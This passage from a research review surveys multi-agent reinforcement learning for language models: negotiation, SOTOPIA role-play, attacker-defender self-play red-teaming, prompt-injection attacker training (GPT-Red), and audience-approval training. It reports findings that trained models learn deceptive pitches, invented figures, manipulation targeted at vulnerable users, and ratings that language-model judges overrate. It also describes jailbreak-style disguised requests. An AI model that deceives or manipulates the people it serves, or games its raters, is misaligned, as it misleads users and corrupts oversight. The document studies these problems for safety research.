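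This experiment involved no voting and didn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't test MACA directly. But it is a reason to compare MACA's debate with a vote among six independent answers, which would take about as much compute. The improvement in single answers doesn't need this comparison, because the trained model gives them without debate.

### Negotiation between opposed values

Questions about values have no correct answer that a majority could find, so in *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) made agreement a condition for reward and had another model rate the solution. The two sides had no payoffs of their own, unlike the buyers and sellers who bargained for profit.

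Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for the training. They range from a hospital with one ventilator and two critical patients to a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas. The researchers also built 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises.

The model being trained, Qwen3-14B, plays one persona, and a frozen copy of its current version plays the other. Each is prompted to pursue its own objective while taking the other's into account. After each turn, GPT-4o-mini checks whether they have settled on a concrete plan. If they agree on one within seven turns, the model being trained writes up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. Otherwise the reward is zero.

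GRPO then adjusts the probability of the dialogue but not of the final write-up, even though the write-up received the score. Anantaprayoon and colleagues consider the write-up the easier task and want the reward to improve the negotiating. But every turn of a dialogue shares the same score, so the proposal that resolved the conflict gets the same credit as the small talk around it.

Each update compares eight dialogues about the same dilemma. Suppose seven end in agreement with a score of 4 and one fails, scoring 0. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1.32, so each successful dialogue gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. A single failure outweighs any difference in quality among the rest. Once failures are rare, most groups contain none, and training on those groups depends on the ratings alone. If failures are independent, the share of groups with at least one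 failure falls from 53% to 22% as the agreement rate rises from 91% to 97%.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to about 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, probably in part because there were fewer zeros.

Anantaprayoon and colleagues compared the resulting model with the original and with a single-agent version trained on open-ended questions without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order. The ranges in the table cover answers generated by always picking the most likely next token and answers generated by sampling.

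| First model against second | Conflict resolution | Value alignment, conflict questions | Value alignment, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation-trained against single-agent | 67.7–72.8% | 49.1–51.4% | 38.4–40.4% |
| Negotiation-trained against original | 57.1–63.0% | 59.4–62.2% | 51.8–63.4% |
| Single-agent against original | 39.8–41.8% | 58.0–62.6% | 68.7–68.9% |

The negotiation-trained model's win rate of 67.7 to 72.8% is partly due to a weak opponent, because single-agent training had made that opponent worse at resolving conflicts than the original model. The negotiation-trained model had a smaller advantage over the original model, and in the 57.1% case that advantage varied by almost ten points between runs. On open questions, which required no negotiation, the single-agent model matched the intended values better.

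Quick agreement is not evidence of a good solution. The single-agent model also reached agreement faster than the original model, in about 1.7 rounds instead of 2.1, but GPT-5.2 judged the original's solutions better. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

### What the ratings reward

In one test case, a therapist's patient confesses to a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. The negotiation-trained model recommended guiding the patient towards a voluntary confession. The original model suggested an anonymous disclosure through a legal intermediary. GPT-5.2 preferred the first answer and objected that the second promised too much by claiming to ensure that the prisoner would be exonerated. But the first answer made the same promise, and its plan fails if the patient refuses to confess.

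The values behind the ratings are also open to dispute. They come from *Collective Agency*, an objective the researchers introduced in earlier work and define as the continual expansion of agency. Its four parts are knowledge, benevolence, vitality and power, which here means the capacity to carry out one's intentions. Much alignment research tries to prevent models from seeking power, so a higher score on this objective is not obviously an improvement, even though the definition ties power to supporting others.

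All the evidence for the method comes from its four developers, who worked on it at Integral AI, one of them as an intern. Language models produced both the training scores and the final comparisons. But GPT-5.2, which made the final comparisons, was not used in training, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of another judge.

The experiments also didn't separate the effect of the dilemmas from the effect of having a partner. The negotiation-trained model practised on dilemmas with opposed personas, while the single-agent model practised on open-ended questions, so either difference could explain the improvement. A useful control would give one model the same dilemmas with both personas in its prompt and ask it directly for a solution.

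### Role-played encounters

Ratings can also cover ordinary social skills. SOTOPIA is a simulated environment in which two models play characters with private goals. For example, one character might want to persuade a friend to join a trip the friend has already declined. A model then rates each character on seven dimensions, one of which is goal completion, scored from 0 to 10.

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used these ratings to choose which conversations a model should imitate. Mistral-7B first learned from highly rated conversations between two copies of GPT-4. It then played both characters and learned from its own highest-rated conversations. On the 14 hardest scenarios, GPT-4 rated the trained model's goal completion at 5.71, close to the 5.89 it gave itself.

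Human raters disagreed, giving the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings grew during training, so the model had partly learned to produce conversations that GPT-4 overrates.

Wang and colleagues also looked for side effects in a scenario where one character wants to injure a third person. The fully trained model went ahead with the plan in four of nine conversations, while the original model did so every time. The fully trained model also used fewer toxic words than the original. But models trained with only one of the two steps went ahead every time and used more toxic words than the original. Nine conversations in one scenario are too few to show that this kind of training generally makes models safer.

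### Credit for single remarks

SOTOPIA-π keeps or discards conversations according to one overall rating, so a successful conversation also teaches its useless remarks. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, addressed this credit assignment problem by giving every remark its own reward. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and estimates how much each remark contributed to the result, on a scale from 0 to 1. If G is the rating for the whole conversation and a(t) is this estimate for remark t, the remark's reward is

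r(t) = G · a(t).

Suppose a character scores 9 for its goal and GPT-4o gives three of its remarks estimates of 1, 0.5 and 0. The remarks receive rewards of 9, 4.5 and 0, whereas assigning the overall score to every remark would give each a reward of 9.

GPT-4o does this separately for three dimensions: achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. Yu and colleagues rescale each dimension to run from 0 to 1 within the conversation, then average the three. In an invented bicycle sale, the seller's question about what the buyer needs might score 0.3 for the goal, 0.7 for the relationship and 1 for knowledge, which averages 0.67. A blunt demand might score 1, 0 and 0.2, which averages 0.4, although it would get the higher reward if only the goal counted.

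These scores can only be computed from a whole conversation, but during training the policy needs a reward after each remark. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model to predict each score from the conversation up to that point. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on single remarks scored by the reward model. The partner doesn't have to answer these new remarks, so the policy learns from their predicted effects. The predictions are based on recorded conversations between GPT models and could be less accurate with other partners.

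When every remark received the full rating for the conversation, training left the model worse at achieving its goals than imitation alone:

| Training method | Goal completion on hard scenarios |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Same reward for every remark, goal only | 5.61 |
| Separate reward for each remark, goal only | 7.21 |
| Separate reward for each remark, relationship only | 7.24 |
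| Separate reward for each remark, all three dimensions | 7.81 |

The partner in these tests was a model trained by imitation. Rewarding good relationships helped the character reach its goal as much as rewarding the goal itself did.

GPT-4o's estimates were useful because its input included what happened after each remark. When Yu and colleagues had it score each remark using only the conversation before it, the model trained on those scores reached only 6.69, slightly below imitation. Raters in the simulated marketplace likewise gave more useful ratings once they had seen how the purchase turned out.

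With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard scenarios, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o itself. On the full set of 90 scenarios it scored 8.31, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 8.42. Another method, AMPO, had already reached 7.50 on the hard scenarios. Yu and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because AMPO writes more than 640 tokens per remark, most of them for reasoning, while their model answers directly.

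Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal. If each remark is rewarded for its contribution to the goal, an accurate rater would reward that claim. SOTOPIA's rating dimensions include following social rules, but the final reward leaves that one out.

### Model ratings and human ratings

Yu and colleagues also asked people to rate conversations. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and partners, so scores can be compared only within each study.

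| Study and agent | Model's rating | People's rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang et al.: GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |
| Wang et al.: fully trained Mistral-7B | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| Yu et al.: Qwen trained with SOTOPIA-π's method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Yu et al.: Qwen rewarded for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| Yu et al.: Qwen rewarded on three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

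Human raters also scored the new method higher than SOTOPIA-π's, but by 0.48 points, about half of GPT-4o's 0.97. Adding the two further dimensions raised GPT-4o's rating by 0.60 but the human rating by only 0.09.

Yu and colleagues conclude that their model isn't reward hacking, since its scores also improved with five different partners and five different model raters. This rules out tricks that work on only one model, but not a style that language models in general overrate, and the human ratings suggest that part of the gain comes from such a style. However, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's rose from 0.67 with SOTOPIA-π's method to 0.87 with the new one, so GPT-4o ranked the conversations more as people did, even though its scores were more inflated.

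### Being chosen and contributing

Credit assignment is also difficult when several agents contribute to one result. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) studies systems in which several agents answer a question, a program called a router picks one answer, and only that answer earns a reward. One obvious rule, winner-take-all, gives the reward to the agent whose answer was picked. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains each agent to maximize its own expected reward from being selected, which can conflict with improving the system's answers.

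In their example, the router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. Agent 1's contribution is the difference between the system's expected reward with agent 1 and its expected reward if agent 2 always answered alone:

| Who is right | Winner-take-all pays agent 1, on average | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0 |
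| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still earns 0.8, all of which would otherwise have gone to agent 2. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 does harm by drawing the router away from the correct answer, and winner-take-all doesn't penalize it. Training therefore rewards agent 1 for making the router more likely to pick its answers, even when agent 2 would have done just as well.

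Giving every agent the system's full reward removes this bias but adds noise, because each agent's reward also depends on chance variation in the others' answers. Ben-Gal and Tong instead subtract a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own answer. Like the baselines used in self-play, this can reduce the noise without changing the average update. When nine agents solved GSM8K problems, they learned faster with this kind of contribution signal than with the shared reward, and could be trained at twice the learning rate. With three agents, the number used in MACA, the experiment showed no difference.

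The same definition of contribution could apply to a remark in a conversation. A developer would have the policy write alternative remarks at the same point, let the partner respond to each, and compare the outcomes, much as Arnesen and colleagues did with speeches in a debate. This requires extra conversations for every remark. Sotopia-RL avoids them by having GPT-4o estimate each remark's contribution from a single conversation.

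## Attacker and defender trained together for safer answers

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by collecting examples, including disguised ones, and training the model to answer them safely. *Red teaming* is the search for requests that get past this training. Once the model handles every request in the collection, it can learn nothing more from them, but people continue to invent new disguises. An attacker that learns alongside the model can keep supplying requests that still get past its training.

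### The red-teaming game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025. One language model alternates between the roles of attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed request, trying to disguise a harmful seed without changing its purpose or to make a harmless seed look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. In both roles, the model first reasons in private.

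WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier, serves as the reward model. It decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender gains points for a harmless answer, and for refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. It loses as many when it gets either wrong, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Suppose harmlessness is worth 2 points and the decision to refuse is worth 1:

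| Request | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +3 | −3 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −3 | +3 |
| Harmless | Helpful | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Harmful | −1 | +1 |

If half the requests are harmful, a defender that refuses everything averages 2 points, while one that always tells harmful requests from harmless ones averages 3.

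In addition to the zero-sum reward, both players earn points for using the right output format, and the attacker earns points for keeping the seed's harmful or harmless intent. Liu and colleagues also normalized the advantages separately for each role, much as *SPIRAL* did for board and card games, and found this critical.

### What the equilibrium theorem promises

The paper's theorem concerns a simplified game in which an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. According to the theorem, the defender answers every possible request safely at a Nash equilibrium.

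To prove this, suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some request. The attacker could then send only that request, and the defender would earn −1. But the defender could earn at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two policies were not in equilibrium.

This requires an attacker that can send any request and a refusal that never scores below zero. In the hypothetical scoring above, refusals stay above zero because harm counts for more than a wrong refusal. "Safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer at zero or higher.

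In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object that the theorem guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender's equilibrium payoff is 0 and the attacker never sends one particular request. The defender could answer that request well 80% of the time, earning 0.5 points per answer, and harmfully 20% of the time, losing 1 point per answer. Its average payoff would be +0.2, above its equilibrium payoff, so the attacker has no reason to start sending the request.

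Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best-scoring answer to every request, including those the attacker never sends. If a refusal scores at least 0, then every answer this defender gives also scores at least 0. This follows almost directly from the definition, and the proof doesn't use the attacker.

Unlike an ideal defender, a real one needs an attacker, because it can train on only a tiny share of all possible requests and the attacker helps choose which ones.

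Liu and colleagues say that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Their runs stopped after 200 updates, and each update relied on a small sample of games against an opponent that was also changing. A penalty also kept the model close to its starting point. According to *DACE* (2026), a later method of the same type, joint training can get stuck, with the attacker repeating a few successful attacks and the defender losing its resistance to earlier ones.

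### Safety gains and their cost

Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had already had safety training. They also trained a copy of the Llama model that had already been altered to rarely refuse anything. For one baseline, they trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, and for another, only the defender, on a fixed set of requests.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on two tests. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and DAN contains prompts that people have used to get models to ignore their rules. Both kinds of training included supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations.

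| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Fixed set | Self-play | DAN: before | Fixed set | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

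Self-play made every model much safer, though none came close to the theorem's perfect defender. Self-play's advantage over the fixed set is clear on WildJailbreak, but on DAN only the altered model shows it. The seed requests came from the plain part of WildJailbreak, so WildJailbreak is closer to the training data than DAN is.

The fixed set was also a weak baseline. The paper's appendix indicates that the set contained only plain requests, while the self-play defender also trained on disguised ones and on 50% more examples in total. Some of the self-play defender's advantage may come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker was learning.

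The baseline shows how a fixed set of training requests can stop exposing a model's weaknesses. The defender trained on it soon gave almost no harmful answers during training, yet half of WildJailbreak's disguised requests still worked on the 14-billion-parameter model. A learning attacker earns points by finding requests that still succeed, so the training examples change as the model's weaknesses change.

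After self-play, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests that look suspicious. Qwen2.5-14B answered 96.9% of them, down from 99.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6%, down from 98.4%. The altered Llama model's rate fell further, from 99.2% to 80.6%. In runs without the ordinary conversations, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.2% of these requests when it reasoned privately first and 52.8% when it didn't.

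Scores on knowledge tests hardly changed, but the models got worse at following exact instructions, such as a required format or length. On IFEval, which tests this, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 80.4% to 74.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 77.3% to 69.3%. Training on the fixed set caused similar losses, so competition between the roles probably did not cause the decline.

Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are a harder test. PAIR, in which another model keeps revising a single request, succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 21.8% of the time before training and 10.8% afterwards. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% afterwards.

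### Why attackers repeat themselves

When the defender is fixed, training gives the attacker no incentive to drop a trick that works. If the defender also learns, it starts to resist the trick, and the attacker has to find another.

To measure this, Liu and colleagues took about 250 attacks from each kind of attacker and had GPT-4o sort them by their main tactic, using a published list of 35. The attacker trained alone used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. The one that faced a learning defender used no tactic more than 29.8% of the time. They also calculated an effective number of tactics,

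2^H, where H = −Σ p · log₂ p

and p is the share of attacks that use each tactic. Four tactics used equally often give 4. The attacker trained alone scored 1.9, and the other scored 4.6.

Training the defender alongside the attacker may only delay the attacker's loss of variety. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one attacker against a frozen defender and another against a defender that was also learning. Tava measured how much each attacker's attacks on the same topic differed in meaning, compared with those of the untrained model. After 12 rounds of attacker training, the attacker facing the frozen defender kept 49.6% of the original variety, while the one facing the learning defender kept 89.1%. Over 24 rounds, updating the defender delayed the loss but did not prevent it.

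The likely cause is that the attacker is rewarded only for success. Attacks similar to the previous round's successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than other attacks, and this advantage persisted after updates to the defender. Each condition had only one run, so the exact figures could change with another seed. *DACE* rewards the attacker directly for using varied strategies and keeps showing the defender old attacks.

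An attacker's success rate can also rise while the quality of its attacks falls. In *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds against an improving defender, but its successes were rated less convincing, with the average falling from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The attacker increasingly got past the defender by straying from the original request.

### Separate models and other rewards

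Sharing one set of weights between the roles saves memory, but what the model learns in one role can affect how it behaves in the other. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite 25% of its seeds, apparently because of its earlier safety training. The Qwen attackers almost never refused. The attacker's influence on the defender is more worrying, because the finished model has also practised writing attacks. Liu and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before anyone releases such a model.

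Wen and colleagues train two separate models in turn and keep the core of the game zero-sum. Their attacker first learns from examples of 20 known ways to rewrite requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) likewise trains the attacker first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also use separate models but drop the zero-sum reward. They point out that an attacker with a zero-sum reward can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. In their game, AdvGame, the attacker wins only if the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. A judge compares two answers at a time instead of scoring each separately.

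Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, though with different judges. Each compared its method with Self-RedTeam and with a version of its own method in which the attacker did not learn to beat the defender:

| Training | Wen et al.: attacks that succeeded | Wen et al.: harmless requests answered | Paulus et al.: attacks that succeeded | Paulus et al.: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
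| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 69.6% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 41.1% | 98.4% |
| Separate models, fixed attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 16.6% | not given |
| Separate models, learning attacker | 19.8% | 96.8% | 8.5% | 94.4% |

The safety gains held and grew, but most of the improvement over Self-RedTeam appeared even with a fixed attacker. In MAGIC, the defender trained against a fixed attacker was more resistant to attacks, while the one trained against a learning attacker refused fewer harmless requests. In AdvGame, a learning attacker roughly halved the remaining successful attacks on WildJailbreak but made little difference on another test, HarmBench (4.7% against 5.1%).

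Other design choices mattered more in AdvGame. Having the judge score answers one at a time raised the success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 30.8%. By default, Paulus and colleagues generate the training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights. Using the current weights instead raised the success rate to 49.5%.

The drop in helpfulness also depends on the model. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is fair for Qwen, but after their training Llama-3.1-8B answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look dangerous, its compliance rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. Wen and colleagues found little loss of general ability in most of their tests, but Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 38.1% to 31.0%.

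Later work has extended the game to conversations of several turns. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a defender trained this way through self-play reduced attack success by 68.3% and 52.6% on two outside test sets. The paper also reports refusals of harmless requests, because a model can lower attack success by refusing more requests of all kinds.

OpenAI has used the approach on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to carry out *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page. The attacker faced a varied group of defenders that were also learning, so that it wouldn't specialize in one defender's quirks. It was rewarded for valid attacks. Each defender had to both resist the attack and finish its original task, so it couldn't get full credit by simply stopping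 work.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in scenarios unlike those it had trained on. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write training prompts for GPT-5.6, which Wallace and colleagues call the company's most robust model against prompt injection to date. The released model is therefore trained on the attacker's examples but does not contain its weights.

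### The judge's definition of harm

All these games depend on the model or program that judges each round. If WildGuard mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender isn't trained to avoid it. Neither player can point out errors to the judge, as a critic can in a debate, so self-play can't correct the judge's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that their models did more than satisfy WildGuard. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a newer classifier, Qwen3Guard, eight of 11 safety measures improved further, by a modest 4% on average. Success rates also fell for the adaptive attacks, which were scored by different judges (GPT-4o for X-Teaming and a HarmBench classifier for PAIR). Their third argument, that several benchmarks are independent of any judge because the requests come with labels, is weaker because a classifier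 still has to decide whether the model refused each request.

In MAGIC, Qwen3Guard supplied the reward and judged the main safety tests. On one of those tests, WildGuardTest, the attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. On HarmBench, where GPT-4o judged PAIR attacks, it fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. Because both the attacks and the judges differ, this comparison can't show how much of the WildGuardTest drop depends on using the same model for reward and evaluation.

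An accurate judge still applies a policy that someone chose. Wen and colleagues count answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as harmful, so their defender learns to avoid those too. A developer who wanted the model to discuss controversial subjects would have to change the judge, because training gives neither the attacker nor the defender an incentive to depart from its definition of harm.

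## Competition for an audience's approval

Shops, political candidates and influencers all depend on how their audiences respond. If a developer trains a model on those responses, the people each text is meant to persuade also judge it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the responses of simulated audiences and found that misleading and inflammatory texts usually became more common.

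### Pitches, speeches and posts

The model turns the description of an electronics product into a sales pitch, the biography of a candidate for Congress into a campaign speech, or a news article into a social media post. The model is instructed to write persuasively while staying faithful to the source text. Each setting has 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For every training source, the model writes two texts. GPT-4o-mini then plays 20 audience members, each with a short biography. Every member reads both texts, writes down some thoughts and picks the product to buy, the candidate to vote for or the post to like. The members don't see the source, so they can't check whether a detail is invented.

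El and Zou compared two ways of training on these choices. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model imitates the text that most members preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback*, their own method, also trains the model to predict what the members thought. It minimizes

−log π(winning text) − λ · Σ log π(thoughts of member i),

where the sum covers all 20 members and λ is 1. A vote tells the model only which pitch won, while a member's thoughts may mention the claim that made the difference.

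They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two small open models, for one pass through the data. Each trained model then competed against its original version on the test sources. GPT-4o also checked every text, using a separate question, or *probe*, for each kind of problem.

### What the headline figures combine

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

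The gains and the harms are in different units. A gain is the number of percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% more sales means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time and the original's 43.7%. The harms are relative changes in the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged, and most of those shares were small:

| Problem | Model and training | Share before | Share after | Relative change | Gain in the same run, in points |
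|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, text feedback | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 5.9 |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% | 2.4 |
| Populist rhetoric | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.69% | 30.01% | +12.5% | 2.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.5 |

The social media figures are the only ones in which the gain and the harm come from the same run. The 6.3-point gain in sales came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which increased deceptive marketing by 5.7%, and the 4.9-point gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback.

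The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of texts three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much better supported. It amounts to about 32 more posts, and all three checks gave nearly the same result.

Flagged texts became more common after training in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and problem. The two exceptions were both for Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell (from 7.78% to 5.53% with text feedback) even though the posts won more likes.

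Deception can explain very little of the success in sales, although El and Zou describe the result as competitive success at the cost of alignment. Even if every additional deceptive pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, deception would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points Llama gained. With rejection fine-tuning, the share of Qwen's pitches that were deceptive rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales hardly changed. By the same calculation, invented figures could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained with its social media posts, so they could have mattered more there.

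### Probes and simulated people

The disinformation probe checks whether a text contains any number that isn't in the source. It catches a post that gives the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article is at least 78. It would also flag a correct number that the model knew from elsewhere, and it would miss a lie without numbers. The populism probe checks for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use without saying anything false. For sales, GPT-4o judges whether a pitch is likely to count as unfair or deceptive, using wording based on US consumer law. One trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone material", although there was no silicone in the product description.

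El and Zou checked 20 examples per probe by hand. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for four probes and on 16 for the fifth, which tests for encouragement of harmful acts. Samples this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would flag about ten of 1,024 harmless pitches. Such errors would affect texts from both before and after training, so they cast more doubt on the small changes than on the large one in Qwen's posts.

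Some of the audience's biographies describe fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou therefore repeated the experiment with members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again. On average, deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%, but disinformation in speeches didn't change and encouragement of harmful acts fell by 5.7%.

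They also tested one trained model on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), about as often as the simulated customers did (55.9%). The study doesn't show that people reward deception, because at a deception rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been deceptive.

### Preference data from the people being persuaded

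Each of El and Zou's records contains a source, two texts and a choice between them. Preference data has the same format, so a developer could run DPO on the records without changing them.

Suppose one pitch for the watch case includes a made-up detail about silicone and the other doesn't mention the material. A rater who has the product description rejects the first pitch, but a customer who sees only the pitches may prefer it because it sounds more specific. The two records then contain the same prompt and pitches but opposite choices, and the format doesn't record why. Training on the rater's choices would teach the model to be accurate, whereas training on the customer's would teach it to make things up.

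A developer can't tell from a dataset's format alone what a model will learn from it. They also need to know who made the choices, what those people could see and what the writer was trying to achieve. A customer, unlike an evaluator, is the person the seller is trying to persuade. The chosen seller gains whether or not the customer does, and the losing seller misses a sale.

Advertisers already produce such data on a large scale. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used records of Facebook ads with the same image and target group but different texts. They marked the text with the higher click rate as preferred, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these pairs and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In a ten-week test with almost 35,000 advertisers, those given this model got 6.7% more clicks per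 view than those given a model trained only to imitate selected ads.

The researchers derived the preference in each pair from the two texts' click rates, after thousands of users had each clicked or not. No rater compared the texts directly. Jiang and colleagues treat each click as a small piece of human feedback. But a user may click because an ad is useful or because it promises too much, and both kinds of click raise the click rate equally.

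In other projects, the objective includes beating a rival ad or making a sale. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) aims to maximize how far a generated ad's click rate exceeds that of the human-written ad for the same item. *RELATE* (2026) rewards conversions, such as purchases, along with the quality and variety of the texts.

### Does the model need a rival?

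*Moloch's Bargain* attributes the harm to competition, but its training involves little competition. The same model writes both texts from the same source, its instructions don't mention a competitor, and neither text is written in reply to the other. Asking the audience to choose between the texts is one way to measure approval. El and Zou didn't test a version in which the audience rated each text on its own, so their results can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of seeking approval.

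Other experiments found similar harm when the model had no rival. In the simulated marketplace described earlier, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead its customers. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the rest.

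In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain. One method used a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion, and sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

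Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive models made more checkable claims in a conversation. That may explain part of El and Zou's result. A model that learns to add specific details has more opportunities to get one wrong, and a probe for unsupported numbers will flag it more often, even if the model hasn't learned that false details work better than true ones. Training on randomly chosen texts would help test this by showing how much of the change comes from fine-tuning alone.

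A rival matters more for the decision to use such a model. A seller has a reason to adopt a trained model if it wins 56% of customers against a competitor's untrained one. If the competitor then trains an equally good model, each seller gets 50% again, but customers read more deceptive pitches from both. According to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025), the paper's name comes from a Scott Alexander essay about this kind of race to the bottom. El and Zou's experiment covers only one round of training, so it doesn't measure such a race.

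There are few practical obstacles to entering a competition for an audience's approval. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single graphics processor. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it rejected the election data but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two models bid against each other for a contract. GPT-4o plays the client, who sees only what the bidders write. A second GPT-4o, the auditor, compares their statements with private profiles that list each bidder's real skills, costs and schedule.

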